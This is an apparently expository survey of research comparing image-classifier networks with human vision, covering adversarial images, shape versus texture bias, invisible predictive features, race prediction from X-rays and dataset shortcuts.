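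The distinction between robust and non-robust features may explain why adversarial images made for ordinary networks affect people so differently from those made for robust ones. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a simple mathematical model to show that an attack on an ordinary classifier doesn't change the label a person would give the image, while an attack on a robust classifier has to alter features closely tied to that label.

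In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks categorize pictures as people do. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two such networks confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "container ship". They made 1,008 of these pictures using four networks, and 60 people chose between the two categories for each.

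Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten viewers of a picture agreed, the networks matched them only about half the time.

The four networks' agreement with people must average 50% whatever people answer, because the two networks in each pair always give opposite answers and their agreement rates add up to 100%. The informative result is that no network stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose judgements followed one of the networks, that network agreed with them at least 85.5% of the time.

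This limitation doesn't apply to the results for 17 other adversarially trained networks, which weren't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better didn't agree with people significantly more often. The comparison between networks and people may still favour people, because the researchers chose the pictures to make networks disagree with each other rather than to make people disagree.

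These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A network can share enough features with people to be useful for finding image changes that would mislead them, yet still place the boundary between two categories differently than people do. Adversarial training only constrains a network's responses to images close to its training photographs. Reznik and colleagues used pictures well outside that range, and people still mostly agreed with one another about them.

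### Whether the true label stays the same

Robustness tests usually keep a picture's original label after perturbing the picture, and count any change in the network's answer as an error. This assumes that no perturbation within the size limit, epsilon, changes what the picture shows.

Elsayed and colleagues state the assumption openly and explain why they need it. If a mistake meant any departure from human judgement, no picture could fool people, by definition. They therefore count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unperturbed photograph. But one of their own examples casts doubt on this rule. It is a perturbed photograph of a cat that looks like a dog even on close inspection, although the cat's long whiskers are still visible. They ask whether it is "objectively a dog" or a cat that fools people, and leave the question open.

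Both the viewers and the network are wrong about this picture if the label depends on what was in front of the camera, but right if it depends on what people see after a careful look, in which case the original label no longer applies. For most of the pictures in the experiment, people abandoned their first impression when they looked longer, so the original label was correct by either standard.

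The assumption that small alterations don't change what people see in an image clearly fails for handwritten digits at the values of epsilon (the limit on how much each pixel can change) that researchers have used. Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label altered digits and counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could move by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, a program changed 21% of the digits, and altering them by hand changed 26%. At 0.4, the program changed 37%. Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so careless viewing can't explain the changes.

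On the digits that the program had changed at an epsilon of 0.3, an ordinary network matched people's new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that epsilon never did. Its training had rewarded it for keeping the original label, which a conventional test would also count as correct.

These limits are more than nine times the usual 8/255 for small colour photographs. Yet Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks limited to 8/255 can also change how people label a picture. They trained a network that classified 73.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under attack, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 perturbed pictures that the network got wrong. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the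 four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid.

For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. One perturbed picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. The other 61% showed nothing clearly. The researchers estimated average human accuracy on the whole perturbed test set at 90.5%, assuming that people would correctly classify every picture the network had got right. Excluding the invalid pictures raised this estimate to 96.5% and the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

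Three raters from the research team are too few to establish the exact proportion, and some of the pictures were hard even without the perturbations. But each rater's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the perturbed pictures than on the originals, so the perturbations had removed or changed something that people use. The 727 pictures also all came from attacks on one very robust network. Attacks on an ordinary network would probably have produced changes that people ignore, as the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest.

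*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect with a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions of a picture. Perturbations within 8/255 changed its label for one picture from "house" to "road" and for another from "sea" to "mountain". When Fort showed the pictures at a lecture, with a short list of possible answers, most of the audience agreed with the classifier's new labels. This evidence is anecdotal, since it covers only two pictures and no counts were published.

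The same note shows why claims about small perturbations need checking. An earlier attack, which had seemed to reduce the accuracy of this kind of classifier to nearly zero, started each round from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change could therefore reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, and Fort reports that the perturbation was plainly visible by then.

Researchers can test the assumption instead of relying on epsilon. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) propose a definition for attacks with no limit on pixel changes, such as those that recolour part of a scene. The label that most people give must be the same before and after the change, and people must not rate the altered pictures as noticeably more modified than real ones. These requirements are separate, since people can notice that a car has an odd colour and still call it a car. In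 a study with 346 people, all six attacks tested failed the second requirement.

The most common label is a poor standard when people disagree. If half the viewers read a digit as 3 and half as 5, a few different answers are enough to change its most common label, even if almost everyone still reads it the same way. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits that lay on the boundary between two of a network's categories or that two networks classified differently. Across 116,715 answers from 246 people, more than half of the images divided viewers. An ordinary network's uncertainty barely predicted which images would divide them (a correlation of 0.08), but after further training on people's answers the correlation rose to 0.74.

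## Experiments that separate shape from texture

An animal's outline and its fur nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so researchers separate shape from texture by making pictures in which the two cues disagree or one is missing. Texture here means a pattern that looks much the same throughout, such as fur or bark. Global shape is an object's overall arrangement and outline, and local shape is the form of its small parts and edges, such as the tip of an ear. Much of the later dispute is about local shape, which is easy to mistake for texture.

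### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. Style transfer adjusts a picture until its layout resembles one photograph and its texture resembles a second. Their best-known example has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. Its top three predictions for the combined picture were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri", a kind of lemur (26.4%), and "black swan" (9.6%).

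The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories. They used only photographs that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

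shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 15 pictures out of 100, the texture category for 45 and something else for 40. Its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%, because the 40 other answers are excluded. Such answers were common in the experiment because style transfer made many of the pictures hard for both people and networks.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to go by shape, the answers hardly changed. Ten more people, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still gave a large share of shape answers, so people apparently find it hard to ignore shape.

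### Silhouettes, scrambled outlines and small patches

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had reached a similar view using a different method in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object and showed them to VGG-19. The network's top answer matched the shape for only five of them, and the correct shape ranked 209th of its 1,000 categories on average. Shape influenced its answers more than texture did for man-made objects, but less for animals.

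Their most telling experiment altered the silhouettes. Scrambling the parts of an outline destroyed the global shape but kept the local edges. This reduced people's accuracy to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the local contour was changed and the overall shape kept, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. The networks were therefore using the shape of small parts of the outline, not the overall shape.

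In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and the vision scientist James Elder repeated the idea with images they called Frankensteins. They cut silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. York University quotes Elder as saying that the results have "all the right local features, but in the wrong places". The Frankensteins confused people but not the networks. The method doesn't work on symmetrical objects, because flipping half of one changes nothing.

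If small pieces of an image are enough for the networks, a network that uses only small pieces should still do well on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge built one in 2019, called BagNet. It is based on ResNet-50, but each of its responses depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and it pools the evidence from all the patches regardless of their position. Geirhos and colleagues report how often the right category was among these networks' five best guesses. The last column shows results for networks trained and tested on pictures whose texture no longer indicated the category.

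| Widest patch the network can use | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet with the textures replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

BagNet reaches 70% accuracy using patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering less than 0.2% of a standard picture. ImageNet's categories therefore don't require global shape. But this result doesn't show that ResNet-50 works like BagNet, and it doesn't separate texture from local shape, because a patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or the rim of a wheel.

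Networks also do badly when pictures have no surface texture. Geirhos and colleagues found that the four networks recognised far fewer black silhouettes than people did, and that the gap was even wider for drawings made only of edges. They interpreted this result cautiously because the networks had never trained on anything like a silhouette, and unfamiliar kinds of pictures can cause failures unrelated to shape. They made the cue-conflict pictures to avoid this problem.

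The gap between people and networks persists. Kato, He and colleagues (2026) tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 altered pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some pictures were black silhouettes, some showed only a patch of texture such as fur, and some repeated a small object until it filled the frame. No network matched the human pattern of success across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. Rhein-Zeitung, which ran the same report, mentions that cats were labelled "crossword puzzle".

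### Training on pictures in the style of paintings

Geirhos and colleagues also tried to change the networks' preference for texture. They redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. This kept the picture's layout but replaced its texture with brushwork unrelated to the category. A ResNet-50 trained only on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same network design trained on the original photographs. They concluded that the texture bias comes from the ImageNet pictures, not the network's design.

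When the network trained on stylised pictures was tested on photographs, its five best guesses included the right category 82.6% of the time. The network trained on photographs scored only 16.4% on the stylised pictures by the same measure. Training on both sets and then again on photographs alone gave slightly higher first-guess accuracy than ordinary training (76.7% against 76.1%). The network trained on stylised pictures was also more accurate under most kinds of noise and distortion, though not under blur.

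Geirhos and colleagues attributed that robustness to shape, which survives noise and snow better than texture does. This was a reasonable guess, but stylised training changes more than one thing. Later work found that stylisation can improve robustness whether or not it makes a network rely more on shape, so they probably had the wrong cause.

### Three faults in the pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict experiment itself, first because its "texture" also contains colour and bits of contour. For bottles and other man-made objects, which have no characteristic surface, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies side by side. Each small bottle in such a picture still has the outline of a bottle, even if the whole may look like a pattern from a distance, so a network that answers "bottle"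 could be responding to shape.

The second fault is that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from across the picture, so the texture category has more influence on the result simply because it covers more area. The third fault is that participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased anyone who was unsure towards the shape.

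There is independent evidence on the second and third points. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues put the texture only inside the silhouette, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced, although the researchers considered those pictures hard to interpret. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) covered computer models of objects with the surfaces of other objects and left the background black. ResNet-50's shape bias was 56% on these pictures, not 22%, so the measure depends on the pictures as well as the network. The background can't explain the whole difference, because Geirhos and colleagues had also picked textures that their networks were certain to recognise, whereas the networks in the newer experiment recognised its textures much less often.

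Cutler and colleagues had 125 students answer by pressing keys instead of choosing icons. The students named the shape correctly 87% of the time when told to go by shape, but the texture only 56% of the time when told to go by texture. People find it easier to go by shape even without the icons, so the icons matter less.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue and measured the remaining accuracy, rather than making cues compete. They used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories.

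- To weaken global shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 3 by 3 squares and shuffled them.
- To weaken local shape, they did the same with a grid of 6 by 6, which leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To weaken colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, with timing similar to that of the earlier experiment. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". The figures below are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

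| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
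| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

After the texture in images was smoothed, the standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting up local shape reduced this to 28%, while people and the vision-language model CLIP both kept 76%. Another version of ResNet-50, with the same design but different training, kept 62%, so the difference between the two versions comes from training. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the texture bias reported in the earlier experiment was probably this reliance on local shape.

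I would trust the comparisons down each column more than those across a row, because the alterations aren't equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the original texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the original shape.

The 6 by 6 shuffle also destroys the global arrangement, so its effect isn't purely local. In further tests on ordinary photographs, Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This result supports their ranking of the cues, but it comes from the same uneven alterations.

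Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Shape, texture and colour overlap, and no filter removes one completely without affecting the others. Shuffling creates false edges between the squares, which could themselves mislead a network. Some of the better-trained networks may have had an advantage because their training included similar alterations, such as blanking out part of a picture. The people saw each picture only briefly and had few categories to choose from, which isn't much like everyday vision.

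The ranking also depends on what the labels describe. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Fields and residential areas have no typical outline, so we would expect any learner that uses whatever predicts the label to rely more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

### Preferring a cue, relying on it and being able to use it

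The two experiments seem to contradict each other partly because they measure different things. For example, a hypothetical network might add up evidence for each category, giving three points for the right texture and two for the right outline, with one point enough to win if no other category has any. It would label a cat with elephant skin "elephant" by three points to two, and texture would win every other such conflict too, so its shape bias would be zero. It would still recognize an ordinary cat with its texture smoothed away, because the outline gives "cat" two points, or with its outline destroyed, because the fur gives "cat" three.

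This network prefers texture, relies on neither cue and can use both. Cue-conflict tests measure only which cue it prefers. Suppressing a cue measures whether the network relies on it, but this misses a cue that the network uses if another can replace it. Testing whether a network can use a cue at all requires images in which no other cue reveals the answer.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures that contain the same 16 square pieces but differ in global shape. In one arrangement the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in another they form an elephant. An image generator produces both pictures at once. At each step it computes how to make the current picture more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then applies both changes together.

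A network scores on a pair only if it gets both pictures right. The wolf and the elephant are made of the same pieces, so a network that ignores how the pieces are arranged can't tell the two pictures apart. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%, of the pairs.

The 86 networks' scores ranged from almost zero to near the human score. Of two vision transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on category labels got 23.6% of the pairs right, and SigLIP, trained on images with text, got 77.8%. DINOv2, trained without labels or text, got 61.1%. The scores are consistent with a test of only 72 pairs, so small differences between networks mean little, but the differences between these three are large. BagNet did no better than chance, which rules out that networks succeed by looking at the seams between pieces.

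Anagrams also test whether networks with a higher shape bias are better at using global shape. Stylised training and adversarial training both raised shape bias a great deal but raised the anagram score little or not at all. This can happen because shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among shape and texture answers, leaving out all others. If training makes the network in the earlier example blind to texture, it might give 15 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 80 others. Its shape bias rises from 25% to 75%, although it recognises no more shapes than before. Across all the networks, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so shape bias accounts for about 41% of the variation in anagram scores.

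To find the source of this ability in DINOv2, Doshi and colleagues restricted which of the transformer's patches could exchange information, one layer at a time. The anagram score collapsed when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with neighbours one or two patches away, but it barely changed when they could exchange it only with more distant patches. This shows that the network was comparing distant parts of the picture.

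### Shading, viewpoint and shape that goes unused

A silhouette leaves out some of what people mean by shape, such as the shading that shows a belly is round. Cutler and colleagues tested the effect of shading by rendering their computer models of objects from 12 angles with mismatched textures, either shaded or as flat cut-outs. With the flat cut-outs, five networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27%. With shading, they named the shape about 46% of the time and the texture 19%. People improved less, from 87% to 92%, because they had less room to improve.

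The views on which shading helped most differed between people and networks. People were 95% accurate on front and side views with or without shading. On views from behind, where the outline is less informative, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more on the familiar front and side views (12 points) than on the unfamiliar views from behind (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. The difference in gains is consistent with that, but the networks were so much less accurate that a gain of the same size may not mean the same thing for them as for people.

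These experiments also suggest that networks contain information about shape that their answers don't reflect. Cutler and colleagues took a vision transformer that had named the shape in 62% of the shaded pictures and retrained only its last layer, which turns internal responses into scores. The network then named the shape in 97.7% of the shaded pictures and 83.4% of the flat ones. The test favored the network because it reused the same 100 objects and many of the same pictures, so the network could have learned those particular outlines. But it could have learned them only if its internal responses already distinguished them.

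*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It divides a network's internal activity into a part for content and a part for style, then uses each part to match silhouettes with edge drawings of the same object. The content part did much better than the style part. A low shape bias can therefore come from how the network's last step weights the information it receives, rather than from a failure to detect shape earlier.

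### Is the design of the network to blame?

Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that convolutional networks which pass information only forwards, from pixels to answer, will keep their texture bias however much data they get. Kayyam holds that filters covering a small area favour local cues, and that only a new design could integrate a whole shape.

This is hard to reconcile, as a claim about bias, with the two versions of ResNet-50, whose dependence on local shape fell sharply with better training. It is more plausible as a claim about global shape, because the best networks on the anagrams were all transformers. But the transformer trained on labels did poorly, so a transformer design isn't enough to do well. The text-trained networks that Doshi and colleagues list are also transformers, so it is difficult to say how a convolutional network would do with the same training.

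Other experiments test whether networks can join up broken outlines, as people do when they recognise a banana from a few disconnected strokes. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognised objects from 12 everyday categories, starting with highly fragmented black-and-white versions. The same group had reported in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) that most networks barely beat chance on such pictures, and that only those trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy.

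Remedies other than size can also work. Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes an experiment with AlexNet, which at first failed to join contours, as the researchers had expected of a network without feedback. It improved dramatically after they changed the training data and made the area each layer responds to grow gradually from layer to layer. So Kayyam is right that design matters, but the change needed here was modest and the network still passed information only forwards.

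### Vision-language models and instructions

CLIP came closest to people when Burgert and colleagues weakened the cues, and SigLIP did very well on the anagrams. Training with captions may help because captions describe whole objects and scenes. But these networks also train on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and neither experiment separates the two possible causes.

Experimenters can also tell chatbot-style models which cue to use. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tried this on cue-conflict pictures in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025). The models gave more shape answers than their image networks would have given alone. Prompts could change how often the models chose shape, but asking for texture often worked better than asking for shape. People, by contrast, name shapes almost regardless of the instructions and struggle to name textures on request.

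Being able to name objects by their shape does not guarantee other basic visual skills. *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (Inside Government, 2026) reports that University of Auckland researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests. The models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes, or even the lengths of lines.

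## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Experiments on shape and texture remove cues that people already have names for. A network may also use patterns that nobody has noticed, and these are harder to test because the experimenter doesn't know what to remove. One way to look for them is to remove information from a picture until people can no longer recognise it, then check whether a network still can. Unlike the perturbations that reverse non-robust features, this method doesn't add a pattern designed to change the network's answer.

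### Fine detail

Imagine a picture, 32 pixels wide, of vertical black and white stripes. If it has two stripes of each colour, every stripe is eight pixels wide and easy to see. If it has 16 of each, every stripe is one pixel wide, and the picture looks plain grey from a few steps away. The picture's spatial frequency is the number of black-and-white pairs that fit across it, so it is 2 in the first case and 16 in the second.

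Any picture can be built by adding up smooth stripes of many frequencies, directions and strengths, and the Fourier transform calculates how strong each one is. Low frequencies carry the large light and dark areas, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as hairs, sharp edges and camera noise. For example, a row of pixels with the values 100, 110, 100, 110, 200, 210, 200, 210 is roughly a step from 105 to 205 plus a fine stripe that alternates between 5 below and 5 above. People notice the step, but a network can also use the stripe.

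*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits CIFAR-10 pictures into a coarse part and a fine part at a frequency of 12, so the fine part contains only patterns that repeat every 2.7 pixels or less. The paper shows eight pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the fine part alone, which people can barely make out. The network misclassified the coarse part, although it looks almost identical to the original. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

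Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the coarse or only the fine part and tested them on ordinary pictures.

| Frequency of the split | Trained on the coarse part | Trained on the fine part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Every network classified at least 93.8% of its own training pictures correctly, but what the networks learned from fine detail barely helped them classify ordinary photographs. Fine detail may carry little information about the category, or the coarse content may have caused errors in networks that had never trained on it. This test can't separate the two explanations.

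Networks also tend to learn coarse patterns first. After one pass through the training pictures, an ordinary network classified about 40% of the coarsest versions correctly, while a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, barely learned to classify them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because people organised and labelled the pictures, so the labels correlate most reliably with what people can see. If they are right, human labels make networks more likely to learn visible patterns but don't prevent them from learning others.

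### A few scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, deleted pixels instead of frequencies. They repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose removal least affected the network's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels were left. In a CIFAR-10 picture, that's about 51 of 1,024 pixels, each with its original colour.

Three networks trained on whole pictures classified these remnants with 92.5% to 94.8% accuracy, within half a percentage point of their accuracy on whole pictures, and with slightly higher confidence. Four people who tried the task averaged 19.2%, compared with roughly 94% for people on whole pictures.

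The comparison favors the networks, because the procedure keeps the pixels that best suit the network it is testing. Carter and colleagues gave the pixels kept for one ResNet-18 to three other networks trained on whole pictures, including a second ResNet-18. Those three networks' accuracy was between 25.8% and 29.2%, much closer to the human score than to the first network's 94.8%.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on remnants of the training pictures, and those networks classified remnants of the test pictures correctly 92.5% to 95.0% of the time. The method also worked when a network of a different design had chosen the pixels. They conclude that the patterns are real regularities in the dataset, not quirks of one network. If so, a network that uses them is doing what it was trained to do, and the fault lies at least partly in the pictures.

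This argument has a gap. A trained network chose the pixels separately for each picture, so the choice can reveal how that network classified the picture. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for aeroplanes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could learn the categories from the pixels' positions, regardless of their colours.

Carter and colleagues' control experiment avoids this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels (51 per image) were right 50% to 54% of the time, about five times the accuracy of guessing. So even randomly chosen pixels contain a good deal of information about the category. The rest of the 95% accuracy could come from the dataset, from how the pixels were selected, or from both. The four human participants had no training pictures, so people might also improve with practice.

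On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed only about 9% of a picture, on average, to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border instead of on the object. For a pizza, they showed the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. People would easily understand these cues if they saw the whole picture, but they wouldn't accept bamboo as sufficient evidence of a panda.

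### Labels from medical records

People can check the label "panda" by looking at the photograph. Labels for medical images can come from patients' records instead, so a network can learn to recognize a category that no viewer can see in the image.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The paper treats race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists widely believe that the task is almost impossible, and *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists do no better than chance at it.

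Gichoya and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. For the label "Black", it equals the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen Black patient higher than a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals whose images the network hadn't trained on.

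None of the obvious explanations accounted for this accuracy. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Capping the brightness of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. However, a network trained on images balanced for disease reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing may have left fewer images for training, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

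When Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the low frequencies, networks still did well on pictures that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for several other alterations. The table combines both sets of results. The frequency bands use the researchers' own scale, on which larger numbers mean finer detail.

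| What the network received | AUC | Trained on such pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 | No |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 | No |
| Only the lungs | 0.68–0.74 | No |
| Everything except the lungs | 0.85–0.87 | No |
| Only frequencies from 100 to 125 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Only frequencies from 125 to 150 | 0.75 | Yes |
| One ninth of the picture, from the top row | 0.87–0.88 | Yes |
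| One ninth of the picture, from the bottom row | 0.60–0.75 | Yes |
| Picture reduced to 4 by 4 pixels | 0.63–0.66 | Yes |

The networks scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on unaltered X-rays from the same collection. For networks trained only on ordinary X-rays, some of the drop probably occurs because the altered images were unfamiliar. The other rows better indicate how much information remains, and some remains in nearly every case, even in 16 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues couldn't trace the signal to any region, frequency or known difference between the patients.

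Networks can also predict a patient's sex from pictures in which doctors didn't expect to find it. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, age to within 3.26 years and, less well, whether the patient smoked (AUC 0.71). Different predictions depended on different parts of the eye, such as the blood vessels or the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This helps locate the signal but doesn't explain how those parts differ between men and women.

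Human perception can't serve as ground truth for either task, however firmly the doctors agree.

### What the race signal might be

Later studies offer several partial explanations. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the signal lies in the shades of grey rather than the structures shown. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, the 2023 study found that the number of pixels of each shade is enough to identify race. This count leaves out anatomy, which could explain why no single region mattered much. But the shades depend on the machine and its settings as well as on the patient's body.

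In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that race prediction depends partly on how staff take and process the X-rays. Correcting for these factors also reduced the networks' tendency to miss disease in underserved groups. Sutariya and Petersen describe the view (the direction from which the machine X-rays the patient) as a major contributor.

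Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, built a system that describes how two sets of X-rays differ. They used it to compare X-rays of patients whom a network had confidently labelled White or Asian. Many of the differences involved medical devices, such as the position of a catheter's tip, and the Asian set had more normal findings. They conclude that non-biological factors largely drive the network's predictions.

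Their evidence is too weak for that. They didn't remove any of the differences to see whether the predictions changed, and their system's top description was right only 47% of the time on their own benchmark. The position of a catheter tip also can't explain predictions from 16 pixels.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), a study of heart scans, reports that networks could still predict race very accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images, and did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. The networks responded most to areas such as the fat under the skin and faults in the image. The signal could therefore come from the patient's body or from the scan.

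The signal may not be specific to images. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that programs can learn race or ethnicity from routine vital signs alone. If groups of patients differ in general health or in the care they receive, X-rays could be one of many records that reflect the difference.

A network that can predict race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues think diagnostic networks appear to use it, but Sutariya and Petersen are more cautious. They cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which the internal responses of a diagnostic network predicted race about as well as those of a network trained on ImageNet. Training on ImageNet photographs wouldn't teach a network to connect race with lung disease, so traces of race may be a by-product of representing the image in detail.

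Sutariya and Petersen also trained their own diagnostic networks and measured how well a new last layer could predict race from the networks' internal responses. On X-rays from another hospital, cropping to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). On X-rays from the original hospital, cropping didn't lower the AUC for race. Most of the signal therefore remains after cropping. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the images during both training and testing can disguise demographic information and improve the detection of disease.

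### Shortcuts and the tank story

A shortcut is a pattern that arises by accident from how people collected the data, and people can often see it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks next to skin lesions, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects drains mostly finds patients who already have a diagnosis. Its performance fell when the researchers left out the X-rays with drains.

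Hospital markings can also be predictive, as with the metal token that helped a pneumonia detector identify the hospital. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, 900 of them from hospital A, and 1,000 X-rays of other patients, 900 of them from hospital B. A network that used only the lettering in the corner to tell the hospitals apart would be right 90% of the time, even on X-rays held back for testing. At a third hospital, with equal numbers of patients with and without COVID-19, it would be right about half the time.

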